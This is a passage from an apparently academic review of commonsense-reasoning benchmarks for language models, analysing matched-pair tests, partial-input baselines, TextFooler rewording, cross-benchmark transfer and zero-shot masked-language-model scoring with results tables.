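Zhou and colleagues, whose 2019 study included the balanced argument items, had already tested pairs without fine-tuning. They compared BERT and RoBERTa with GPT, GPT-2 and XLNet on seven benchmarks: WSC, the two multiple-choice tasks from ComVE's pilot, SWAG, HellaSwag, argument comprehension, and a new set in which one sentence of each pair has the wrong conjunction, such as "before" instead of "but". Each model chose the sentence whose words had the highest average probability given their context. RoBERTa-large did best, averaging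 67.0% across the tests, compared with 94.5% for people.

The researchers then wrote a "dual" for some items in WSC, the ComVE pilot and argument comprehension by adding, deleting, swapping or substituting words. In one original item, the choices are "People usually like wealth" and "People hardly like wealth". In the dual, "hate" replaces "like", so the right answer changes from "usually" to "hardly". They wrote 75 duals with each method and counted a model as consistent if it got both the original and its dual right or both wrong.

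| Model | Add | Delete | Swap | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 24% | 24% | 51% | 24% |
| BERT-large | 26% | 26% | 54% | 27% |
| XLNet-large | 36% | 39% | 36% | 23% |
| RoBERTa-base | 20% | 27% | 46% | 36% |
| RoBERTa-large | 29% | 33% | 55% | 44% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With 75 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 11 points, but most of the scores outside the swap column are clearly below 50%. The models tended to give the same answer to both items. The researchers took this as a sign that models learn commonsense "at the surface".

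The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that sentence probability is a poor test of whether a model can respond to a changed word. A model that assigns "usually" a higher probability than "hardly" after "People" may choose "usually" whether the verb is "like" or "hate". What it has learned about wealth could shift the two probabilities in the right direction without reversing their order. This would also help explain why most models did better on swaps, which introduce no new words. The results don't show how much a fine-tuned model could do, because fine-tuning can teach it to discount common words. Consistency is also different from pair accuracy, since a model that got every item wrong would be perfectly consistent.

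### Com2Sense

In ComVE, a model only has to rank two statements, but Wang and colleagues wanted later studies to be able to judge the nonsensical statement on its own.

*COM2SENSE* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark of about 4,000 pairs of true and false sentences, in which models judge each sentence alone. In one true sentence, a mop is better than a broom for cleaning up spilled milk. Replacing "milk" with "cereal" makes it false. The pairs cover physical, social and temporal knowledge, and many involve numbers. For example, a person who earns $1,500 a month can afford a rent of $500 but not $3,000.

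Crowdworkers wrote the Com2Sense pairs in a game against a RoBERTa-large model fine-tuned on ComVE. They saw the model's prediction for each sentence, could revise their wording, and earned a bonus of at least 50 cents, several times the base pay, for each sentence it misclassified. The model misclassified at least half of the sentences without any revision. After the first 2,000 pairs, the researchers retrained the model on the new data. Three annotators checked every item, and the researchers discarded pairs in which the model had classified both sentences correctly.

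They used 20% of the pairs for training and 70% for testing. The table also includes T5, a different kind of model that generates text, and UnifiedQA, which is T5 with extra training on question answering. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Model | Single sentences | Both right | Same verdict on both | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 51.8% | 12.9% | 77.8% | 9.3% |
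| RoBERTa-large | 59.4% | 33.3% | 52.1% | 14.6% |
| T5-large | 60.6% | 41.8% | 37.4% | 20.7% |
| UnifiedQA-large | 60.8% | 34.8% | 52.1% | 13.1% |
| DeBERTa-large | 63.5% | 45.3% | 36.5% | 18.2% |
| UnifiedQA-3B | 71.3% | 51.3% | 40.1% | 8.6% |
| People | 96.5% | 95.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% |

Human accuracy barely fell when people had to get both sentences of a pair right, even though they judged the sentences separately and in a shuffled order. The human figures are probably a little high, because they come from 100 pairs and ten of the best workers. Every model's accuracy fell by at least 18 points. BERT-base called both sentences true or both false in more than three quarters of the pairs.

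A model can have higher pair accuracy without having better judgment. T5-large beat UnifiedQA-large by seven points in pair accuracy, even though their ordinary accuracy was the same. T5-large gave the two sentences of a pair different verdicts more often, but when it did, it was right 67% of the time, compared with 73% for UnifiedQA-large.

The scores also understate what RoBERTa can do in general, because the researchers kept only pairs that a RoBERTa model had at least partly failed. Phang and colleagues found the same kind of bias against models used as filters. This bias cannot fully explain the low scores, since T5 is a different kind of model and also did badly.

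### Missing knowledge or a badly set threshold?

A model that classifies sentences one at a time needs a threshold for how plausible a sentence must be to count as true. Suppose it scores the milk sentence 0.9 and the cereal sentence 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, it labels both true and fails the pair, although it ranked them correctly.

Singh and colleagues gave DeBERTa-large both sentences of a pair and asked it to choose the true one. It scored 70.6%, seven points higher than on single sentences. They suggest that choosing between sentences makes surface cues easier to exploit. But choosing also requires no threshold, so the gain could also be due to removing errors that the threshold caused.

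The 70.6% should not be compared directly with the pair accuracy of 45.3%, because guessing gives 50% in one case and 25% in the other. As a rough correction, suppose a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the pairs and guesses the rest:

$$k + \frac{1-k}{2} = 0.706 \;\Rightarrow\; k = 0.41, \qquad k + \frac{1-k}{4} = 0.453 \;\Rightarrow\; k = 0.27$$

With the same correction, people score 93%, so removing the threshold closes only about a fifth of the gap between DeBERTa and people. The threshold therefore doesn't explain most of DeBERTa's failures on Com2Sense.

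Pair accuracy can still vary a lot for reasons unrelated to knowledge. In a separate experiment on training size, T5-large was again trained on 20% of the data and scored 60.7% on single sentences, almost the same as before, but its pair accuracy was 34.3% instead of 41.8%. The test sets were different, but both were large enough that sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap. T5 probably labeled both sentences in a pair the same way more often.

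Training on complete pairs reduces this problem. Singh and colleagues trained DeBERTa-large on 800 sentences from 800 different pairs and, separately, on 800 sentences from 400 complete pairs. Using complete pairs raised ordinary accuracy from 56.5% to 63.5% and pair accuracy from 19.0% to 40.5%. When the training set includes both the milk and the cereal sentence, a model can't fit the labels by attending only to the words they share. Adding more data helped less. Tripling the training set raised DeBERTa's pair accuracy from 41.5% to 48.5%, and almost all of that gain came from the first doubling.

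Sensitivity to wording could also cause inconsistent answers. The two sentences in a pair differ in both wording and meaning, so researchers can't tell from a failure which difference the model mishandled. To find out, they would need a third sentence that rewords one of the two without changing whether it is true.

*WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) reworded WinoGrande's validation sentences so that the blank came last. All ten language models in its main comparison did worse, with Llama 2 70B falling from 78% to 70%. The drop can't be attributed to wording alone, because the scoring also changed. On the original sentences, the paper compared the probability of the words after the blank, which are the same for both candidates. On the reworded ones, it compared the probability of the candidates themselves, so a model could favour a more common word, as in the special-word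 test. Memorisation is not a good explanation either, since Pythia models also did worse on the reworded sentences, and the paper found none of the originals in the Pythia training text.

In the thesis *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, Porada (2025) likewise found that language models do well on standard benchmarks but often fail after slight changes that should not confuse a person.

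### Pairs for newer models

In February 2026, a question spread online: should you walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? Many chatbots recommended walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. A model may answer "drive" because it accounts for this, or only because it is biased towards driving. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations with CORE-100, a set of 100 matched pairs. In one version of each scenario, an unstated constraint rules out the easy option, and in the other, a small edit removes that constraint. For example, replacing a couch with a lamp makes the object light enough to carry.

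Selectivity measures how much more often a model chooses the cautious option when the constraint applies than when it doesn't. A model that always makes the same choice scores zero.

| Model | Cautious when needed | Cautious when not needed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
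| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| People | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

The ten models, tested in July 2026, were far better at getting both versions of a scenario right than BERT-family models were at Com2Sense, and the best one matched people. The human score is slightly inflated, because the same people's ratings decided which items to keep. Testing only the first version of each scenario would have overrated all ten models, and Claude Opus 4.6 would have ranked first instead of fourth. In 19 of the 100 scenarios, its usual answer to each version was the cautious one.

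Li and colleagues also measured answer probabilities in seven models with downloadable weights, varying the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and using a trip to a coffee shop as a control. In all seven models, driving became more probable relative to walking as the distance grew, and at any given distance it was more probable for the car wash than for the coffee shop. Yet at 100 metres, six of the seven still gave walking to the car wash the higher probability. The purpose of the trip had shifted their probabilities in the right direction, but not by enough to change the answer. This pattern fits a threshold problem, though the word "car" may also make "drive" more probable by simple association.

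## Removing input, rewording it and switching benchmarks

Matched pairs take a lot of work to write, and most benchmarks don't have them. Researchers can also test a fine-tuned model by removing part of each question, by rewording it, or by switching to another benchmark about everyday facts. Branco, Branco and colleagues (2021), in *Shortcutted Commonsense*, did all three with RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned as a siamese model on each of four tasks:

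- Argument comprehension, in Niven and Kao's mirrored version: choose the warrant that connects a reason to a claim.
- ARC: answer multiple-choice science questions from school exams. Branco and colleagues used only the harder part of this set.
- PIQA: choose the better of two ways to reach a practical goal.
- CommonsenseQA: answer a short everyday question by choosing one of five words or phrases.

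To build PIQA, Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2019) showed workers a project from a do-it-yourself website and asked for a goal, a solution and a "trick", a similar solution that fails. To make an outdoor pillow, for example, the solution is to blow into a trash bag and tie it with a rubber band, and the trick is to do the same with a tin can. The researchers then removed easy items using AFLite with BERT-large as the filter. On the remaining items, BERT-large scored 66.8%, less than the smaller GPT, and RoBERTa-large scored 77.1%. People scored 94.9% on the development set.

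To build *CommonsenseQA*, Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) took groups of concepts from ConceptNet that all have the same relation to one source concept. Crowd workers wrote questions that mention the source concept, each with a different member of the group as its answer. The dataset has 12,247 questions.

### Removing part of the question

Branco and colleagues ran the partial-input test on RoBERTa and on COMET(BART), a text-generating model further trained on a database of commonsense facts. The full-input scores here appear to be the best of five runs. RoBERTa's averages were 0.5 to 2.4 points lower.

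| Task | Part removed | Chance | RoBERTa, full | RoBERTa, partial | COMET(BART), full | COMET(BART), partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument comprehension | reason | 50% | 83.1% | 78.5% | 79.5% | 78.2% |
| PIQA | goal | 50% | 79.5% | 73.5% | 79.4% | 72.4% |
| ARC | question | 25% | 43.5% | 24.5% | 42.2% | 34.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | question | 20% | 73.8% | 21.8% | 72.7% | 18.4% |

With the goals removed from PIQA, RoBERTa kept four fifths of its margin over chance. It kept a much smaller share on COPA, where it scored 59.6% from the alternatives alone.

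Branco and colleagues also removed the answers and kept the question, but the results are uninformative because a siamese model that sees only the question gives every candidate the same score. Accuracy was 49.5% on PIQA, 22.7% on ARC and 19.6% on CommonsenseQA, which is exactly the share of items in each benchmark whose first answer is right.

Some argument-comprehension questions may be answerable without the reason. For example, given the claim that Google is not a harmful monopoly, a person can guess that the warrant about other search engines not redirecting to Google supports it, even without seeing the reason, which is that people can choose not to use Google. So the 78.5% could come from understanding.

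It could also come from a cue that the mirrored instances leave in place. In the Google item, the claim and the right warrant both contain "not". Negating the claim removes its "not", so the right warrant becomes the one without "not". A model could get both instances right by choosing the warrant with "not" only when the claim has it too. Niven and Kao had suspected that BERT used word combinations of this kind when trained on mirrored data. Branco and colleagues didn't check for them.

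CommonsenseQA's answer choices alone revealed almost nothing about which one was correct, probably because of how Talmor and colleagues built the dataset. Each concept in a group is the right answer to some question, so a model that prefers one of them does better on one question and worse on the others, much as with mirrored instances.

However, a score near chance does not prove that a dataset has no cues. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) gives an example from SNLI, a sentence-inference dataset similar to MNLI. In several training items, the first sentence describes a child smiling at a camera and the second says the child is crying. A model can learn to predict a contradiction when "camera" appears in the first sentence and "crying" in the second, and a test that removes the first sentence will miss this. CommonsenseQA could contain similar links between questions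 and answers. The ARC result also shows that one model's failure is weak evidence that cues are absent, since COMET(BART) scored nine points above chance on answers that RoBERTa couldn't use.

### Ruling out answers by commonsense

Chen, D'Arcy and colleagues (2019) argue in *CODAH* that a model may be able to identify absurd answers in their benchmark without the question. The benchmark has 2,801 questions in SWAG's format. Most of the writers were computer science students, who earned course credit for questions that a BERT model answered incorrectly. BERT-large scored 67.5% on CODAH with the full input and 52.2% with the answers alone, where chance is 25%.

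In one wrong answer in CODAH, a man picks up his phone to call his mother and tell her that he doesn't have his phone. A reader can reject this answer using common sense, without seeing the context. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that cues such as answer length may also have contributed to the 52.2%.

Branco and colleagues considered the same objection for PIQA. They replied that it would require one solution in each pair to be blatantly nonsensical, and that this is not the case. But they give no count, and 73.5% accuracy doesn't require every pair to be like that. A person who could reject the wrong solution on sight in 47% of items and guessed on the rest would score 73.5%. The pillow item can be solved on sight, because nobody can inflate a tin can. In another item, the solutions are to spray with alcohol or with water and then sweep away, and only the goal, killing fruit flies, shows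 which is better. Branco and colleagues did not test how well people do without the goals, so we can't tell how much of the 73.5% must be explained by surface cues.

People and models might also infer the missing question from the answer choices. One PIQA item offers a choice between putting beef, cheese and lettuce "onto" or "into" a hard shell, so the goal is obviously to make a taco. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) found that newer language models often do this. Twelve models received only the answer choices to 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. All twelve scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, where chance is 25%.

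They then read 180 reasoning traces for ARC from three of the models. Some traces used shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it looked like the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or guessed the missing question. These guesses matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time when the model answered correctly and 9% of the time when it answered wrongly. The models may have seen some of these questions in training, though none of the guesses repeated the original wording. The traces also may not show how the models chose their answers.

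Some of the successes did depend on flaws in the items. One question was which of four things could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle.

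*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) automates this distinction. It counts an item as having a shortcut only if language models can answer it without the question and fail to reconstruct the question. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, models could answer 83% of items from the choices alone, but only 6% counted as having shortcuts. The check's results matched a human annotator's judgments on about 82% of items. It flagged slightly more of GoldenSwag (34%) than of HellaSwag (31%), so cleaning HellaSwag did not remove these shortcuts.

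Ten recent models averaged 86% on the PIQA items with shortcuts and 92% on the rest. On CommonsenseQA the figures were 70% and 78%. If these models owed their scores to shortcuts, we would expect them to score higher on the items with shortcuts. But the comparison is confounded, because the other items include some whose question the models could reconstruct, and these are probably easy.

None of this establishes how RoBERTa got 73.5% on PIQA without the goal, because RoBERTa is a much weaker model than GPT-5 and produces no reasoning to inspect. But the result does limit what a PIQA score can show. Including the goal raised RoBERTa's accuracy by only six points, to 79.5%, so most of that score is not evidence that it can match a solution to a goal.

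The 73.5% comes from a separate model that was never given a goal, so it doesn't show that the model trained on full inputs ignores the goal either. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether full-input models ignore part of the input in sentence inference. They took items that a partial-input model got right and edited the part withheld from that model so that the right label changed. Models trained on the full input still used the edited part, overriding strong cues in the rest. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and found that full-input models may still rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data.

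The same test would work for PIQA. In the fruit fly item, changing the goal to settling dust on a patio would make water the better choice.

### Rewording with TextFooler

To reword the test items, Branco and colleagues used TextFooler, a program that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*. It replaces words until the model's answer changes:

1. Delete each word in turn and measure how far the model's probability for its original answer falls. Rank the words by this drop, leaving out common ones such as "the".
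2. For the highest-ranked word, find up to 50 words with similar vectors, and keep those that are the same part of speech.
3. Try each replacement, and discard it if a separate encoder rates the new sentence as too different from the old one.
4. If any replacement changes the model's answer, use the one that keeps the sentence most similar, and stop. Otherwise keep the one that lowers the model's confidence most, and go on to the next word.

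TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing about 17% of the words. On the four commonsense tasks, Branco and colleagues report these results:

| Task | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after | Relative drop | Relative drop, COMET(BART) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 73.8% | 53.6% | 27% | 31% |
| Argument comprehension | 83.1% | 47.6% | 43% | 36% |
| PIQA | 79.5% | 30.6% | 62% | 64% |
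| ARC | 43.5% | 15.7% | 64% | 75% |

In one ARC item, all four options begin with "the ability to". When TextFooler changed "ability" to "capacity" in a wrong option, RoBERTa switched to that option. This is a real failure because the meaning is the same and, since a siamese model scores each option separately, the new word must have raised the wrong option's own score.

Many other replacements may have changed the meaning. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) found in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that TextFooler had turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". When they asked people whether its changes preserved meaning, the average rating was 3.28 out of 5, close to "not sure".

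They then looked for stricter settings at which people would agree that the meaning was the same, and settled on a similarity of at least 0.9 between the old and new words and 0.98 between the old and new sentences. With these settings and a grammar check, TextFooler's success rate against BERT on five tasks fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. Without the sentence threshold, it was 23–45%.

Branco and colleagues knew of this problem and adopted the 0.9 threshold for words, but they set the sentence threshold at 0.9 instead of 0.98 and didn't ask people to check the results. The drops would probably have been much smaller at 0.98, though the exact difference is unknown. Even strict thresholds may let bad replacements through, because *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) found that similarity scores do not reliably exclude words that change the meaning.

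Rewording is especially likely to introduce errors in PIQA, because about 60% of its solution pairs differ by only one or two words. If one solution says to rub a shower door with dryer sheets and the other says bed sheets, a slightly wrong synonym can turn the right solution into a bad one.

The drops also measure the worst case. Suppose each harmless rewording has a 2% chance of changing the model's answer, and the program tries 30 of them. If these chances are independent, at least one will succeed with probability

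$$1 - 0.98^{30} \approx 0.45$$

A model that is stable under 98% of rewordings would then lose almost half of its correct answers. The program also gets more attempts on longer text. PIQA's solutions average 21 words, while CommonsenseQA's answers often have only one or two, so length alone may explain some of the difference between the tasks. The percentages are therefore poor evidence of shortcuts, although individual cases such as "ability" and "capacity" show that RoBERTa can be sensitive to irrelevant wording.

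### Switching benchmarks

Branco and colleagues also tested RoBERTa on each task after fine-tuning it on a different one, whose cues should be of little use there:

| Fine-tuned on | Argument comprehension | ARC | PIQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument comprehension | 83.1% | 31.0% | 57.1% | 29.3% |
| ARC | 58.9% | 43.5% | 62.7% | 34.3% |
| PIQA | 59.7% | 23.0% | 79.5% | 55.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 62.7% | 38.4% | 68.7% | 73.8% |
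| Chance | 50% | 25% | 50% | 20% |

Accuracy fell in all 12 cases but stayed above chance in 11. The exception was the model trained on PIQA, which scored 23.0% on ARC. This is hard to explain, since the same model did well on CommonsenseQA, where the items also consist of a question and short answers. On PIQA, the model trained on CommonsenseQA had a margin over chance 63% as large as that of the model trained on PIQA, without having seen a PIQA label. Cues peculiar to PIQA's training set cannot explain that margin.

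Kejriwal and Shen (2020) had run a larger comparison in *Do Fine-tuned Commonsense Language Models Really Generalize?*, with a system that combines several RoBERTa models. Besides HellaSwag and PIQA, they used aNLI (which of two hypotheses explains what happened between two events), Social IQA (questions about people's motives and reactions) and CycIC (general questions, some of which need logic). They used the same system throughout and changed only the layout of the items.

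| Fine-tuned on | aNLI | HellaSwag | PIQA | Social IQA | CycIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aNLI | 81.9% | 61.1% | 70.2% | 53.1% | 44.2% |
| HellaSwag | 68.1% | 83.5% | 69.9% | 51.5% | 35.1% |
| PIQA | 68.0% | 56.4% | 75.6% | 51.0% | 37.1% |
| Social IQA | 68.8% | 60.4% | 68.7% | 76.9% | 50.8% |
| CycIC | 62.8% | 49.0% | 62.8% | 49.3% | 81.1% |
| Chance | 50% | 25% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

They measured the loss as a share of the accuracy that the system reaches when trained on the same benchmark:

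$$\text{loss} = \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{same}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{other}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{same}}}$$

The drop from switching benchmarks ranged from 7% (aNLI to PIQA) to 57% (HellaSwag to CycIC). Every drop was significant at the 99% level in comparisons of models on the same test items.

Kejriwal and Shen considered several other explanations before attributing the losses to bias in the datasets. Narrow subject matter does not predict the losses, because PIQA, which covers only physical tasks, had the smallest. The benchmarks also seem similarly difficult, since the system scored between 76% and 84% on each when trained on it. They also argue that the number of options can't explain the losses, which were usually larger on Social IQA, with three options, than on HellaSwag, with four.

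This measure depends on the number of answer options, however. A model that falls to chance loses 34% on PIQA but 75% on CycIC. A fairer measure is the share of the margin over chance that a model keeps. Models trained on other benchmarks kept between 50% and 79% of that margin on PIQA and between 25% and 50% on CycIC. The average across all 20 combinations was about half. The share is still highest on PIQA, but the range is narrower than the original losses suggest.

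Kejriwal and Shen also suspected that some answers in aNLI and PIQA look likelier regardless of the question. Their evidence was that when all the models trained on other benchmarks were wrong, they always gave the same wrong answer. But each question has only two options, so models that are all wrong must give the same answer. Kejriwal and Shen proposed removing the question as a proper test, and Branco and colleagues' results on PIQA a year later fit their suspicion.

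### Format or missing knowledge?

A model may fail on a new benchmark because the items look unfamiliar. PIQA's candidate answers are instructions, while CommonsenseQA's are mostly single words, so a scoring method that works for one may not suit the other.

After training on SWAG, BERT-large scored 84.2% on SWAG but only 41.3% on CODAH. The two benchmarks have the same format, so format can't explain the drop. However, CODAH's writers were trying to fool a BERT model trained on SWAG, so they were aiming for a low score.

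Chen and colleagues then trained the SWAG-trained model on about 560 CODAH questions, and its accuracy rose to 63.2%. Training on those questions without SWAG gave 51.6%, so SWAG training added about 12 points once the model had some practice with CODAH. A few hundred questions can't contain most of the facts that the others need, but a model can learn from them what CODAH's questions are like or which cues its writers left. Either way, testing a model on a new benchmark with no practice understates how much of its training carries over.

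Format still matters for newer models. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve language models on medical questions, first with answer choices and then without. Accuracy fell by 31.3 points on average, and by at least 24 for every model, although the questions covered the same facts. Part of the drop occurred because the models could no longer guess among the options or eliminate some of them.

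If fine-tuning fits a model too closely to one benchmark, a method that leaves the pretrained weights unchanged might transfer better. Ma, Ilievski and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Strategies for Generalizable Commonsense Reasoning with Pre-trained Models*, compared fine-tuning with two such methods. Prefix-tuning trains a small set of extra vectors in each layer, and Autoprompt searches for a few extra words to add to the input. The experiments used GPT-2 and BART, which generate text, so the results may not apply to BERT-family models.

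One of their tasks was ProtoQA, which asks for typical answers to questions such as "Name a vegetable that people like to steam". When they removed all training items whose answers shared words with the test answers, fine-tuning lost the most accuracy, prefix-tuning lost less and Autoprompt's accuracy hardly changed. On a second task, writing a sentence from given words, prefix-tuning also did slightly better than fine-tuning when the training and test words overlapped little, but Autoprompt never produced meaningful sentences.

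They also made small edits to 30 ProtoQA questions so that the right answers changed, and had people judge BART's answers:

| Method | Original questions | Edited questions | Answers repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 54.8% | 42.3% | 44.7% |
| Prefix-tuning | 53.6% | 42.3% | 44.7% |
| Autoprompt | 43.7% | 30.9% | 38.1% |

All three methods lost between 11 and 13 points, and prefix-tuning did no better than fine-tuning on the edited questions. The lighter methods depend less on the specific answers in the training set, but that did not make the model more sensitive to changes in the question. Ma and colleagues did not test transfer between benchmarks.

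### The search for a cause

Branco and colleagues tested two possible explanations of their results, the first being that RoBERTa had memorized test items. They searched its pretraining text and similar collections for sequences of 8 to 13 words from the test items. They found no matches for argument comprehension, and matches for 1.2% of ARC items, 5.1% of CommonsenseQA and 13.2% of PIQA. Leaving out the matching items changed RoBERTa's accuracy by less than one point on each task. On ARC, RoBERTa scored 71.4% on the matching items and 43.2% on the others, but only 14 items matched.

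They also applied Niven and Kao's measures to single words and word pairs. The most widespread cue in PIQA is "a", with 10% coverage and 52% productivity. A rule based on it would score 50.2%. In ARC, "and" has 41% productivity but only 6% coverage, so a rule based on it would raise accuracy from 25% to only 26%. No cue they found comes close to explaining the 73.5% accuracy on PIQA without the goal.

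Many weak cues could still add up, as they seem to in COPA and in ComVE's subtask B. Branco and colleagues suggest that the models use more complicated patterns, such as particular words in particular positions, but they don't identify any. Their case for shortcuts is therefore indirect. It relies on the models doing well on incomplete inputs and badly on reworded ones, which neither memory nor simple word cues explain. It doesn't consider that RoBERTa may have used commonsense to reject some of the solutions.

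Their best evidence is that CommonsenseQA did well in all three tests. Models scored near chance on it without the question, lost the least accuracy when it was reworded, and did best on each of the other tasks when trained on it. The researchers take this to mean that it contains fewer cues. But PIQA, which they consider one of the worst affected, was by far the best training set for CommonsenseQA. Models trained on PIQA and tested on CommonsenseQA kept 65% of the margin over chance, about the same as in the other direction (63%). PIQA and CommonsenseQA also have the largest training sets, with 16,113 and 9,741 items, against 2,420 for argument comprehension and 1,119 for ARC. This difference in size may explain much of why they transferred better.

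## What the models can judge before fine-tuning

Most of the experiments so far tested models after training on labelled items, so their scores mix what the models learned in pretraining with what they learned from the labels. A model tested without that training cannot have learned that ComVE's writers tend to put "elephant" in the nonsensical statement, because it has not seen the labels. If it still scores above chance, its advantage must come from pretraining. This rules out only cues learned from labels, because pretraining also teaches a model which words are common and which occur together, and either could favour the right answer.

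### Scoring a sentence by masking its words

Before fine-tuning, BERT has no output layer for choosing between sentences, but it can predict masked words. *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) describes how to turn those predictions into a score for a whole sentence. The procedure masks one token, records the log-probability that the model gives to the true token, restores it and moves on to the next. The total is the sentence's pseudo-log-likelihood:

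$$\text{PLL}(S) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(w_t \mid \text{all the other tokens of } S)$$

It is "pseudo" because each prediction uses the words on both sides, so the predictions do not multiply into a true probability for the sentence. They can still rank two sentences. Researchers call this zero-shot scoring, since the model trains on no examples of the task. Here is a pair with invented probabilities:

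| Masked word | "Fridges hold turkeys" | "Fridges hold elephants" |
|---|---|---|
| first | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| second | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| third | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| Sum of natural logs | −11.5 | −16.1 |

The turkey sentence has the higher score, so the model picks it. Suppose "pheasants" replaces "turkeys", the first two probabilities stay the same, and the model gives the rarer word a probability of only 0.00004. The total falls to −16.3, and the elephant sentence now scores higher. This can happen even if the model has learned that a pheasant fits in a fridge, because "pheasants" is an unusual word.

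Longer sentences have more terms and so tend to get lower totals, which is why many researchers divide by the number of tokens. Words that the model splits into several tokens, such as "pheasants" into "pheas" and "ants", score too high because each piece is easy to guess from the other. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, fix this by also masking the later pieces of the same word. They found that the choice of scoring method changes results even on closely matched sentence pairs.

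### The ComVE pilot

*Does It Make Sense?* scored its 2,021 statement pairs this way in 2019. BERT chose the sensible statement in 70.1% of pairs and ELMo, an older kind of pretrained word vector, in 69.4%, while people scored 99.1%. (The paper's text describes ELMo as the better of the two, but its table shows the reverse. The difference is 14 pairs, well within sampling error.) Both models were about 18 standard errors above chance. BERT was weaker at choosing the reason, scoring 45.6% compared with 33.3% for guessing, and ELMo did no better than guessing.

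The researchers also "fine-tuned" both models, but apparently on sentences expressing ConceptNet facts, not on labelled pairs. This raised ELMo to 74.1%. After training on text that included "New York is a city" and "the USA is a country", for instance, ELMo could tell that New York is in the USA, not the other way round. BERT did not improve on the statements and got worse at choosing reasons. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that BERT's pretraining text already contained enough of this knowledge, or that the extra training tied it too closely to the new sentences or damaged what it had learned from next-sentence prediction. They report that, with or without the extra training, their models failed on pairs that need an inference, such as "I'm too full for lunch, so I'm going for a walk" against "so I'm going to eat more".

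Researchers have since run the same test on other encoders. Zhou and colleagues got 69.4% with BERT-large, 75.0% with RoBERTa-base and 79.2% with RoBERTa-large. *An Application of Pseudo-Log-Likelihoods to Natural Language Scoring* (Abramson and Emami, 2022) reports 73.3% for ALBERT-xxlarge.

### What fine-tuning adds

On the competition data, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large scored between 92% and 95%, and fine-tuned ALBERT-xxlarge usually scored about 95%. RoBERTa-large therefore had about two thirds of its final margin over chance before fine-tuning, and ALBERT-xxlarge had about half. These shares are rough because seven annotators wrote the pilot pairs and crowdworkers wrote the competition pairs, so one set may be harder than the other. Scoring the models on the competition's 1,000 test items before fine-tuning would give a proper comparison.

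Fine-tuning could produce the rest of the margin in several ways. It could adapt the model to the task's format. A masked-word model estimates which words a writer would use, and labelled pairs can teach it to stop penalising a sentence for containing an uncommon word such as "pheasants". The model's vectors may also carry information about the sizes of animals that hardly affects its word predictions, and a new output layer could learn to use it. Finally, the model could learn surface cues, such as the dataset writers' habit of writing nonsense about elephants.

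ALBERT-xxlarge scored six points below RoBERTa-large before fine-tuning but usually scored higher afterward. The initial gap is too large to be sampling error on 2,021 pairs. Probability scoring must have missed something that ALBERT could already do or could quickly learn, which might be commonsense knowledge or an ability to pick up surface cues.

Training on very few examples can help separate these explanations, because a handful of items can show a model what the task is but can't teach it hundreds of weak word cues. On COPA, Abramson and Emami report 72.4% for RoBERTa-large with no training on the task. The model averaged about 78% with eight training examples in the prompting experiments described earlier, and reached 87.7% with ordinary fine-tuning on all 500. The gain from eight examples is probably due to format, though the two experiments also used different wording for the items.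 Any of the three explanations could account for the further gain from full fine-tuning.

### Where untrained ALBERT does well and badly

Abramson and Emami applied the method to ALBERT-xxlarge on a wide range of benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Guessing | ALBERT-xxlarge, no training | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | 50% | 81.1% | 92.0% |
| COPA | 50% | about 80% | about 99% |
| WinoGrande, largest training set | 50% | 76.7% | – |
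| WinoGrande, development set | 50% | 62.1% | 94.1% |
| PIQA | 50% | 70.0% | 94.9% |
| aNLI | 50% | 66.8% | 85.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 52.5% | 88.9% |
| Social IQA | 33% | 48.3% | 86.9% |
| Argument comprehension, original | 50% | 49.3% | 90.9% |
| Argument comprehension, balanced | 50% | 55.4% | 90.9% |

ALBERT also did well on TimeDial, a test of choosing suitable time expressions in a conversation. Each item has two right and two wrong options. ALBERT ranked both right options above both wrong ones in 76.1% of items, slightly more than the 74.8% reported for T5, a larger model that had been fine-tuned.

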